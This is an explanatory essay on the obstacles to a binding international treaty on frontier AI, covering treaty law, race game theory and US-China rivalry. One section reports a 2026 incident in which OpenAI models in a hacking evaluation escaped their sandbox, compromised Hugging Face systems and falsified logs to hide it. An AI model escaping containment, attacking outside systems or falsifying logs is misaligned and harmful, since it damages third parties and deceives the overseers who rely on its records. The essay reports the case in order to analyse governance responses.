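# Why a binding international treaty on advanced AI is hard to reach, and where private developers fit in

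## What a binding agreement on advanced AI would be

A binding international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty in which states accept legal duties over how the most capable AI systems are built and released. No such treaty is in force. Proposals for one multiplied after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The worries behind the proposals range from people using these models for cyberattacks or biological weapons to humans losing control of the systems, and experts disagree about how likely that last outcome is. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found three common reasons for going beyond national law: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so no government can check compliance alone; harm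 from AI crosses borders; and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A convention, protocol or pact can therefore be a treaty, while a document called a charter may not be one. A companion text, *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), extends the definition to agreements with international organisations, which matters here because the European Union joins treaties in its own name.

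A state becomes bound by a treaty in several steps, and it can stop at any of them. First, negotiators agree on the text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption fixes the wording but does not yet bind any state, including those that voted for it. States then sign. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it, but states usually sign major treaties subject to ratification, the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound. Domestic politics comes in between signature and ratification, when a parliament may have to vote and ministries may have to check the text against existing law. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree before the president can ratify.

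After states ratify a treaty, it still has to meet the condition its text sets for entering into force, often a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no condition, every state that negotiated the treaty has to consent. Once the treaty is in force, each state that has ratified it is a party. It must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. The treaty does not bind states that stay out, which are called non-parties. Entry into force can take years. States finished the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

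The only example for AI so far is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states.

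The world's first binding AI treaty was at that point not in force for anyone. Signature still has a limited legal effect under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Portfolio reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a text with the form of a treaty whose present use is mostly to signal support. Governments get credit when they sign but take on the burdens later. The EU could go first because it already had a detailed AI law through which to implement the convention.

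The alternative to a treaty is soft law, which consists of declarations, principles and codes that state expectations without creating legal duties. The standard example is the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Governments adopted them in 2019 and updated them in 2024. More than 40 countries endorse them, as Pasqua notes in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, and an OECD database lists over 900 national policies and initiatives in line with them. That number is limited evidence of their influence, since a policy can match a broad principle without being based on it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international AI texts, describes the G20's version of the principles as a political commitment with no legal obligation.

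Governments can write soft law quickly and revise it easily, and it sometimes becomes binding law. Pasqua, for example, traces parts of the EU's AI Act to voluntary ethics guidelines from 2019. But soft law cannot compel a state or company to follow guidance it finds inconvenient.

### Binding is not the same as strict

A text is binding if it creates legal duties, however much or little it requires. People often use the word as though it meant "tough".

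The Council of Europe convention is formally binding but requires little of frontier model developers. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention acquired no obligation aimed at general-purpose models by doing so. A state can further reduce its obligations under a treaty by making a reservation, a statement on joining that excludes or modifies some provisions for that state. A reservation is not allowed if the treaty forbids it or if it defeats the treaty's purpose.

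Voluntary arrangements can demand more than most treaties do. In 2026 the US government provided for official scrutiny of frontier models before their release. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and the tests are classified, but a company that takes part lets officials examine its most valuable product before any customer sees it. Under one proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, an international body would certify countries against agreed AI standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. According to the proposal, states can reach working agreements of this sort without a treaty, though the trade restriction would still do economic harm.

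Whether an agreement is legally binding and how much it demands are separate questions, but each affects the other. *The Design of International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Guzman, explains that features that make a promise more credible improve compliance by increasing the losses that follow a violation. A state deciding whether to accept those features has to weigh the better behaviour it will get from others against what it will lose if any party, including itself, breaks the agreement. States may therefore accept a binding agreement because it demands little, or a demanding one because they can abandon it. For this reason, the number of "binding" AI texts is a poor measure of progress. Most advocates of a treaty want the hard combination of demanding legal duties and some means of checking compliance.

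### What it takes to build a frontier model

How demanding a treaty obligation is depends on what it regulates. Training a model means running software that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, data centres that can power and cool them for weeks or months, and researchers who know how to make the process work at that scale.

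Scholefield and colleagues found that most treaty proposals set a threshold above which their rules apply, measured in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. One reason is that more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Researchers call this pattern scaling laws, though it is only an observed regularity. Another reason is that compute depends on physical chips, which governments can find, count and withhold more easily than ideas.

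A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, do nearly all of this work. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. According to Chesterman, a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the chokepoints of frontier AI (compute, cloud services, model development and deployment) and decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

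Because of this concentration, a treaty among very few governments could cover most frontier AI development, an option climate negotiators never had. But those governments have the most to give up, and the people who make the daily decisions work for companies, which cannot sign a treaty.

### What a treaty might require

Proposals differ enormously in ambition. The main kinds of duty are these:

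- **Report incidents.** Each party tells the others when a frontier model causes serious harm or comes close to it. The cost is some embarrassment and some commercially sensitive detail.
- **Test before release.** Each party makes its developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and in many proposals the results decide whether development may go on. Some add audits of a company's security and safety procedures. Testing is an immature science: the UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report. Countries would also need to accept one another's results, because a government's testers may get deep access only to models from their own jurisdiction.
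- **Cap training.** Nobody trains a model above a set amount of compute. Some versions reserve the range above the line for a single international laboratory, and a few draw a still higher line that even the laboratory may not cross.
- **Ban a capability.** The rule names the danger itself, for instance a system that can copy itself without human help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level of skill. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives both examples and presents such a ban as possible in principle but an unsolved problem. Its attraction is that compute is only a stand-in for risk.
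- **Share benefits.** States that lead in AI promise others, perhaps including rivals, a share of future gains. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on agreements about AI agents, describes the hope that such bargains could head off arms races. The weak point is timing, since the leader has to pay later, when it may need the others less.

The more a treaty demands of states, the harder it is to agree on, verify and enforce. Suppose two rival states agree to report incidents, and one of them hides a few. The honest state loses very little, so weak checking can be enough. If they instead agree to cap training and one secretly continues, the cheat gets better models and whatever commercial and military advantage those bring, while the honest state has held itself back for nothing. Each side will therefore want much stronger assurance before accepting a cap, which means letting inspectors closer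 to its chips, code and secrets. Giving them that access is itself a sacrifice, which makes the deal harder to accept. If the inspectors do find a violation, the other parties must be able to impose a serious penalty.

States that cannot deploy a weapon give up little by agreeing to limit it. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and Chesterman observes that they tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as their capacity to deploy such weapons grew.

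Countries sometimes accept binding limits despite the cost. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them to phase out chemicals that whole industries used, and Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Manufacturers' ability to develop substitutes helped a great deal, but it is much less clear what could replace a frontier model.

One reply is to start with light commitments and deepen them later. Under a framework convention, states first agree on aims and broad duties, then negotiate detailed protocols, as they did on climate change. The scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour this route for AI, though Scholefield and colleagues report that the two concede the opening text might be too broad. Human rights law also began with wide participation and shallow commitments, but it took decades to deepen, and frontier AI is probably advancing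 too fast for that.

### What exists so far

Besides the OECD and G20 principles, international texts on AI include a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO (the UN's cultural and scientific agency), a G7 code of conduct for developers, and a series of summit statements that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 led to a scientific panel on AI, which first met in July 2026. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while at least a hundred states had joined none.

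Nearly all of this is soft law. The one treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's, which concerns human rights and by late October 2026 had only one of the five ratifications it needs. No treaty limits the development of frontier models, and Britain's Manchester Compact is only a proposal. Events so far have largely matched the prediction in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term and that progress would rely at first on non-binding agreements.

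### What makes an obstacle structural

Some of the reasons no treaty exists are temporary, such as a hostile government, a clumsy draft, or a minister busy with other work. New people or better luck could remove them. Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis, and a serious AI accident might lead reluctant governments to negotiate.

*Treaty-Following AI* picks up once negotiations begin. Even if states opened talks after a crisis, out of genuine concern and in good will, skilled and honest diplomats would still face two important problems from the start. Monitoring thorough enough to show that a state complies may also expose its secrets, and a leading state would still have trouble guaranteeing today that it will share its gains in ten years.

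A structural obstacle is one that remains even if the negotiators are competent and sincere. It lies in the incentives, the technology or the rules of international law, and only a change in one of these can remove it.

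## Why states that fear the risks may still keep racing

A government can think advanced AI is dangerous and still build it as fast as it can. This is usually explained as a collective-action problem, in which each state does what is best for itself given what it expects from the others, and all of them end up worse off than if they had held back together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe today's developers in these terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and draft a treaty to halt them. The institute, a US organisation, wants nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely.

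The argument that states may keep racing despite fearing the risks has three premises: leading in AI is valuable, a state that holds back alone loses the lead, and states cannot trust their rivals to hold back too. Each premise is partly true, and the false parts affect what a treaty could do.

### Testing the premises

The strongest version of the first premise is that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a national advantage that no rival can match, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes this advantage as the key goal of the competition between the United States and China. The prospect of a rival gaining it makes second place look like a threat to a country's existence.

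In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the China analyst Paul Triolo argues that US officials adopted this idea without saying what the advantage would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it years earlier in a discussion of open and closed research, not of great-power rivalry. Triolo worries that the belief does damage whether or not it is true. As companies approach the supposed finish line, neither the US nor China will know how close the other is. A government that thinks it is losing might consider attacking data centres or, in China's case, moving against Taiwan, where the American companies' best chips are made. This is a good criticism of the premise as a claim about technology, but the premise still explains why states race, because governments act on what they believe.

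The lead also has commercial value. Chatham House puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese AI investment at $98 billion for 2025, and most of that money is presumably invested for profit. But any benefit depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Scher and colleagues think nobody currently could, in which case the winner would suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else. So a state cannot estimate the value of the lead without also estimating the risk.

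On the second premise, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A long unilateral halt would therefore lose the lead. But a country that is six months ahead could use three of those months for extra testing and still be in front, and reporting incidents would hardly slow it. The premise is therefore a strong argument against long pauses, but not against most of the lighter duties a treaty might contain.

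Distrust, the third premise, can grow even among states that want peace. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this as the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours arm in response because they cannot be sure of its intentions, and everyone is less safe. AI is especially prone to this because the same data centre can serve a hospital or a cyberattack unit. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 despite their distrust, because their satellites could count launchers. Scher and colleagues likewise assume low trust and try to make up for it with inspections. The premise is defensible if it means that rivals cannot be trusted without verification.

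### A worked example

A small game shows how the premises fit together. Two states each choose to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a state:

- both restrain: 6 each
- one races alone and wins: 10 for the winner, 1 for the state that falls behind
- both race: 5.5 each on average, since each has an even chance of getting 10 or 1
- catastrophe: −100 for both, whoever caused it

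Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe whenever either state races. If its rival holds back, a state that races can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, compared with 6 if it also holds back. If its rival races, it can expect 4.445 from racing and −0.01 from holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and can expect 4.445 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

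Now let the chance of catastrophe be *p*. Racing against a restrained rival is worth 10 − 110*p*, which drops below 6 once *p* passes 4/110, or about 3.6%. Above that probability, a state that expects restraint does best by restraining itself. But if the rival is already racing, joining in adds no further danger and raises the state's payoff from 1 to 5.5 in the worlds where everyone survives, so racing is still the best reply. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would keep to a deal if it were sure that the other would.

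If a second racer increases the risk, for example by leaving both sides less time for safety work, restraint can become the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose the risk is 5% with one racer and 10% with two. Against a racing rival, restraint is then worth −4.05 and racing −5.05.

| Risk of catastrophe | Rival restrains: restrain or race | Rival races: restrain or race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
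| 1% if anyone races | 6 or 8.9 | −0.01 or 4.445 | Always race |
| 5% if anyone races | 6 or 4.5 | −4.05 or 0.225 | Copy the rival |
| 5% with one racer, 10% with two | 6 or 4.5 | −4.05 or −5.05 | Always restrain |

What a treaty has to do differs by row. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break the deal even if it is sure the other will keep it, so the treaty has to make cheating unattractive. In the assurance game, the treaty mainly has to give each side confidence that the other will comply. At a 5% risk, a state should restrain itself only if it is at least 74% sure that its rival will too, while at 10% (again the same whether one state races or both do), about 37% is enough. In the last row, states that see the danger accurately will hold back without a treaty.

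Whether governments race depends on how large each *believes* the risk is. Suppose one puts it at 1% and the other at 5%. The first races regardless, and the second, which would have been willing to hold back, races in response. In this game, one unworried state is enough to prevent a deal unless the treaty changes that state's payoffs.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 1 in 4 chance of things going very badly, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Taken at face value, those figures are high enough to rule out the prisoner's dilemma. But they estimate the overall risk from AI, while the game depends on how much of that risk racing causes. The officials who decide may also think the risk is much lower. Scher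 and colleagues add that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would come with or without him. A frightened player in an assurance game reasons the same way once he expects everyone else to race.

The value of −100 for the worst outcome is also arbitrary. Changing it to −1,000 lowers the 3.6% threshold to 0.4%. Two governments could therefore agree exactly on the odds and still play different games because one cares more about the worst outcome.

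The strongest claims that racing is unavoidable tend to assume the situation in the first row of the table. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists five conditions for a "structural tragedy" and argues that AI development meets all of them more severely than nuclear weapons did. One condition is that each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but this stops being true as the perceived risk rises. Dasdan's main real-world test is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. This is weak evidence about how governments at peace would behave, because the two sides were already fighting each other.

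### Racing with less care

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice as a contest between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability *minus* safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

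Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which gives it a score of about *s* − *d* if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it scores *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is *d*/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving enmity doubles safety to 0.6, while halving the lead instead reduces safety to 0.15.

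So the worst case is a close race between enemies, and Triolo's complaint about zero-sum thinking in Washington is in effect that *e*, the level of enmity, is too high. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information, because teams that know everyone's capability take more risks than teams that don't. This does not necessarily count against inspections, which would also reveal capability, because teams in the model cannot make agreements and so can use what they learn only to race better.

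### Why more time and more members may not help

In theory, repeated interaction can sustain cooperation between states. A patient state will not cheat if doing so means losing cooperation for good. In the 1% version of the example, restraint can hold if each state values the next round at least about 65% as much as the present one, though this ignores the fact that a catastrophe would end the game. Dasdan points out that such results also require the game to continue indefinitely and each side to see what the other does. AI makes both conditions harder to meet, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a state that expects a decisive advantage within a few years has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

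Patience can also delay a deal, as James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Before states can enforce a deal they have to choose one, and they usually want different ones. Fearon models this stage as a contest in which both sides hold out, though delay hurts them both, until one gives in. When states care more about the future, the eventual deal is easier to enforce, because each side has more to lose by breaking it. But good terms are also worth more to them, because the terms will last, so both sides hold out longer.

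A permanent cap on AI is about the hardest case for Fearon's bargaining stage because it could decide which states lead for decades. Negotiators could lower the stakes of the first bargain by making the terms temporary and renewable, but a state that expects the deal to lapse soon has less reason to keep it.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found a similar problem with treaty membership. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his models, when cooperation would achieve a great deal, such an agreement often holds only two or three countries. It can attract many when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it. This is because members can punish a country for leaving only by cutting back their own efforts, and when those efforts are very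 valuable, cutting back hurts the remaining members too. A country that knows this will leave and keep most of the benefit.

For AI, a pact between the United States and China might be enough for a while, because so much frontier development happens in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-China halt without global enforcement would hold until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in almost every other country with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. These measures would change the payoffs that produce Barrett's result, so his pessimism would not carry over directly. But AI is worse than his environmental cases in one respect, because a country that stays out of an AI treaty might end up in the lead, while one that stays out of a pollution treaty benefits from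 the cleaner air that other countries' cuts produce.

### The gap between the United States and China

The United States is ahead of China, but probably not by much. After the two countries' September 2026 summit, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by the US-funded broadcaster VOA, said that America keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Scher and colleagues allow six months for catching up, a rough estimate from 2025 that is consistent with his view. Any such figure is uncertain because developers do not release everything they build.

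The gap looks much larger in hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent had an interest in saying so because he was defending US chip restrictions, which the Commerce Department had tightened four days earlier.

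The United States has a small lead over China in AI models and a large one in chips, so each country can believe that its position will improve with time. Washington can expect its advantage in chips to prove decisive eventually, while Beijing can expect to catch up because its models are only a few months behind and its domestic chip industry is growing. McGuire thinks this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

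The gap also makes a freeze hard to agree on. If each country has to stop where it is, the follower stays second. If both may build up to a common ceiling, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Either version therefore gives one side a reason to refuse, even if both sincerely want to stop. A promise to share the benefits could make up for the loss, but only if the losing side believed it.

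In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader could make itself safer by pulling further ahead, since a bigger lead leaves more room for safety. This is a fair argument for chip controls, but it works only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. Triolo argues that the controls have blocked progress on an international safety regime, which cannot work without China. Controls may increase both the lead and the enmity, and in the model only the ratio between them matters.

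### Does agreement need a crisis?

Perhaps only a crisis can change states' incentives to race. Chesterman argues that major institutional change requires one, noting that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons followed the gas attacks of the First World War. Chatham House similarly suggests that durable AI governance may emerge only when the political damage from inaction clearly outweighs the burdens of coordination.

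The list is persuasive but selective, because it matches existing institutions to earlier disasters and omits disasters that led to nothing. It also leaves out some long delays. The atomic agency began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and by then the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs. Chesterman himself accepts that quick action is sometimes possible, citing the Montreal Protocol. Governments agreed to that treaty mainly to prevent future harm, though the discovery of the ozone hole two years earlier had frightened people.

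Chatham House's wording has a different weakness, because almost nothing could refute it. Whenever states agree, one can conclude that the costs of inaction must have become high enough. It is more useful to test whether a visible disaster would move governments when warnings have not. In the worked example, a disaster would raise officials' estimate of the risk. An increase from 1% to 5% would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which makes agreement possible. But racing would still be each government's best reply to the other's racing, so the two would have to find a way to stop together.

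### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own. They had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. VOA, citing Reuters, puts the number of agents at nearly 700 and reports that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

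According to OpenAI, the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The models were meant to attack something, but not to leave the test. An unreleased system got out, did real damage to another company and covered its tracks, which was close to a textbook warning for anyone worried about loss of control.

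The White House's first public response was to monitor the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Congress was quick to introduce bills. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems. IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident* also describes a bipartisan proposal for mandatory security audits. Senator Mark Warner argued that the incident supported his bill for pre-release government testing, which he had proposed before the disclosure.

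In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that legislation essentially no longer had a chance of passing before the November elections. That month, President Trump and the heads of the main US developers signed an accord on AI regulation, but AP describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits.

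In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. As drafted, it might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Pressure to regulate continued, though. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it by early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The White House had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is hard to say how much of this pressure came from the Hugging Face incident, since several other alarming events happened in the same months.

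The most relevant result between the United States and China is a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents. The two governments agreed to it around their September summit, together with a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts who spoke to VOA named an agent breaking into foreign systems as a likely trigger for a notification. Trump and President Xi Jinping had already discussed AI and agreed on talks in May, two months before the breach (Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*), so at most the breach gave the talks a concrete subject. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes roughly that view, citing the incident as a reason to keep talking while warning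 that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue.

Paul Triolo told VOA that before the United States and China can notify each other of AI incidents, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious ones, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Bessent said explicitly that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

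None of these steps limits how fast either country builds. This fits a weak form of the crisis thesis, since a modest scare led to limited measures, mostly domestic or voluntary. It does not show that a larger disaster would produce a treaty, and a single breach of one company's servers was unlikely to show that. Waiting for a worse crisis is also risky, because by then governments might no longer be able to check each other's promises. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more widely the hardware may spread and the more likely it is that AI will be speeding up its own development, both of which would make a halt harder to verify.

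## Which states would have to consent, and what they say

A crisis might persuade some governments to negotiate a treaty, but they could not impose it on the rest. A treaty binds only the states that join it, unlike a national law, which also binds those who opposed it. Any state can therefore refuse to join, and for frontier AI, the states whose refusal would matter most are those that would give up the most by joining.

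### Several chances to refuse

Many disarmament bodies work by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty during negotiations by formally objecting. If a conference votes instead, the states that lose can still refuse later by not ratifying the treaty.

The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions met each of these problems. India blocked consensus on it at the Conference on Disarmament in 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and in 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Thirty years after the General Assembly vote, it is still not in force, although almost every state has stopped testing.

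The Senate's two-thirds rule makes American consent especially hard to get. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty that the president negotiated and most of the Senate supports. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. Presidents often avoid this vote by using executive agreements, which can still bind the country, or political deals, which are not legally binding. Barack Obama chose a political deal for the 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018. A rival that has to give up years of AI development would probably want a commitment that is harder to abandon. China has no comparable hurdle, because the Communist Party leadership controls the body that ratifies treaties.

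Treaties also take years, and the policy writer Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments will keep changing their minds about AI during that time, reopening earlier compromises with each change. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. It almost failed once AI became a political issue, because the ministers who took over had little reason to trust bargains that officials had made with other priorities in mind. A treaty has the same weakness, made worse because dozens of governments may change their minds at different times.

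### States a treaty could not do without

A state is indispensable if the treaty would fail without it. Which states are indispensable depends on what the treaty requires. A duty to report incidents could work fairly well with only the states whose companies build frontier models. A cap on training would also need the cooperation of other states that could supply or host a training project.

| Role | Main examples | What happens if they stay out |
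|---|---|---|
| Developing frontier models | United States, China | Most frontier development continues outside the treaty |
| Making advanced chips and their memory | Taiwan, South Korea | New chips reach developers that the treaty does not cover |
| Making the machines that produce chips | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Non-parties can build their own chip factories sooner |
| Hosting large data centres | Gulf states, Malaysia | Developers can rent computing power beyond the reach of inspectors |

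The United States and China are the only states whose consent is indispensable to almost any version of the treaty. The Netherlands is nearly indispensable to a treaty that imposes a cap, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips.

Taiwan is an awkward case because its leading manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Taiwan cannot join most treaties, since few states recognise it and China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan make a declaration about AI similar to the one it has made about nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States. China has tolerated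 this arrangement for decades, which is encouraging, but chips are far more important to Taiwan's economy and security than its reactors were.

States that supply chips can sometimes control how data centres in other countries are used without those countries' consent. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. The host countries did not have to sign anything. Such controls reduce the number of states that need to join a treaty, but only while the hosts cannot buy good chips elsewhere.

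### The autonomous-weapons talks

In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

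Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on new rules. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones (2026). A group of government experts had reached consensus on what a set of rules might contain, but not on whether it should be binding, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

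Much of the dispute was over the word "negotiate". Some delegations refused to let the mandate include it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference settled on "develop" ("elaborate" in CNA's account). The experts now have two years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding text was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, called the result a missed opportunity.

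The outcome was a little better than in 2021, when the previous review conference only sent the subject back to experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes much the same positions at that meeting: Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, and the United States preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law. Over the next five years, armies used more and more AI in wars, while diplomacy produced a deadline and stronger wording.

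In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where one objection cannot stop a resolution. Such a resolution expresses the majority's opinion but cannot create a treaty duty for the minority, and the same would be true of one on frontier models. The Geneva talks also suggest that states may agree on the content of AI rules but not on their legal status, since those with the most to lose can accept sensible principles and still refuse to be bound by them.

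Some of the difficulty applies only to weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, warned that even individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. By contrast, few actors can build a frontier model, so a useful agreement could start with far fewer states. An army expects its weapons to harm the enemy, whereas a developer that loses control of a model may harm its own country first. A government that takes this risk seriously has a selfish reason to accept limits on models, and that reason doesn't apply to drones.

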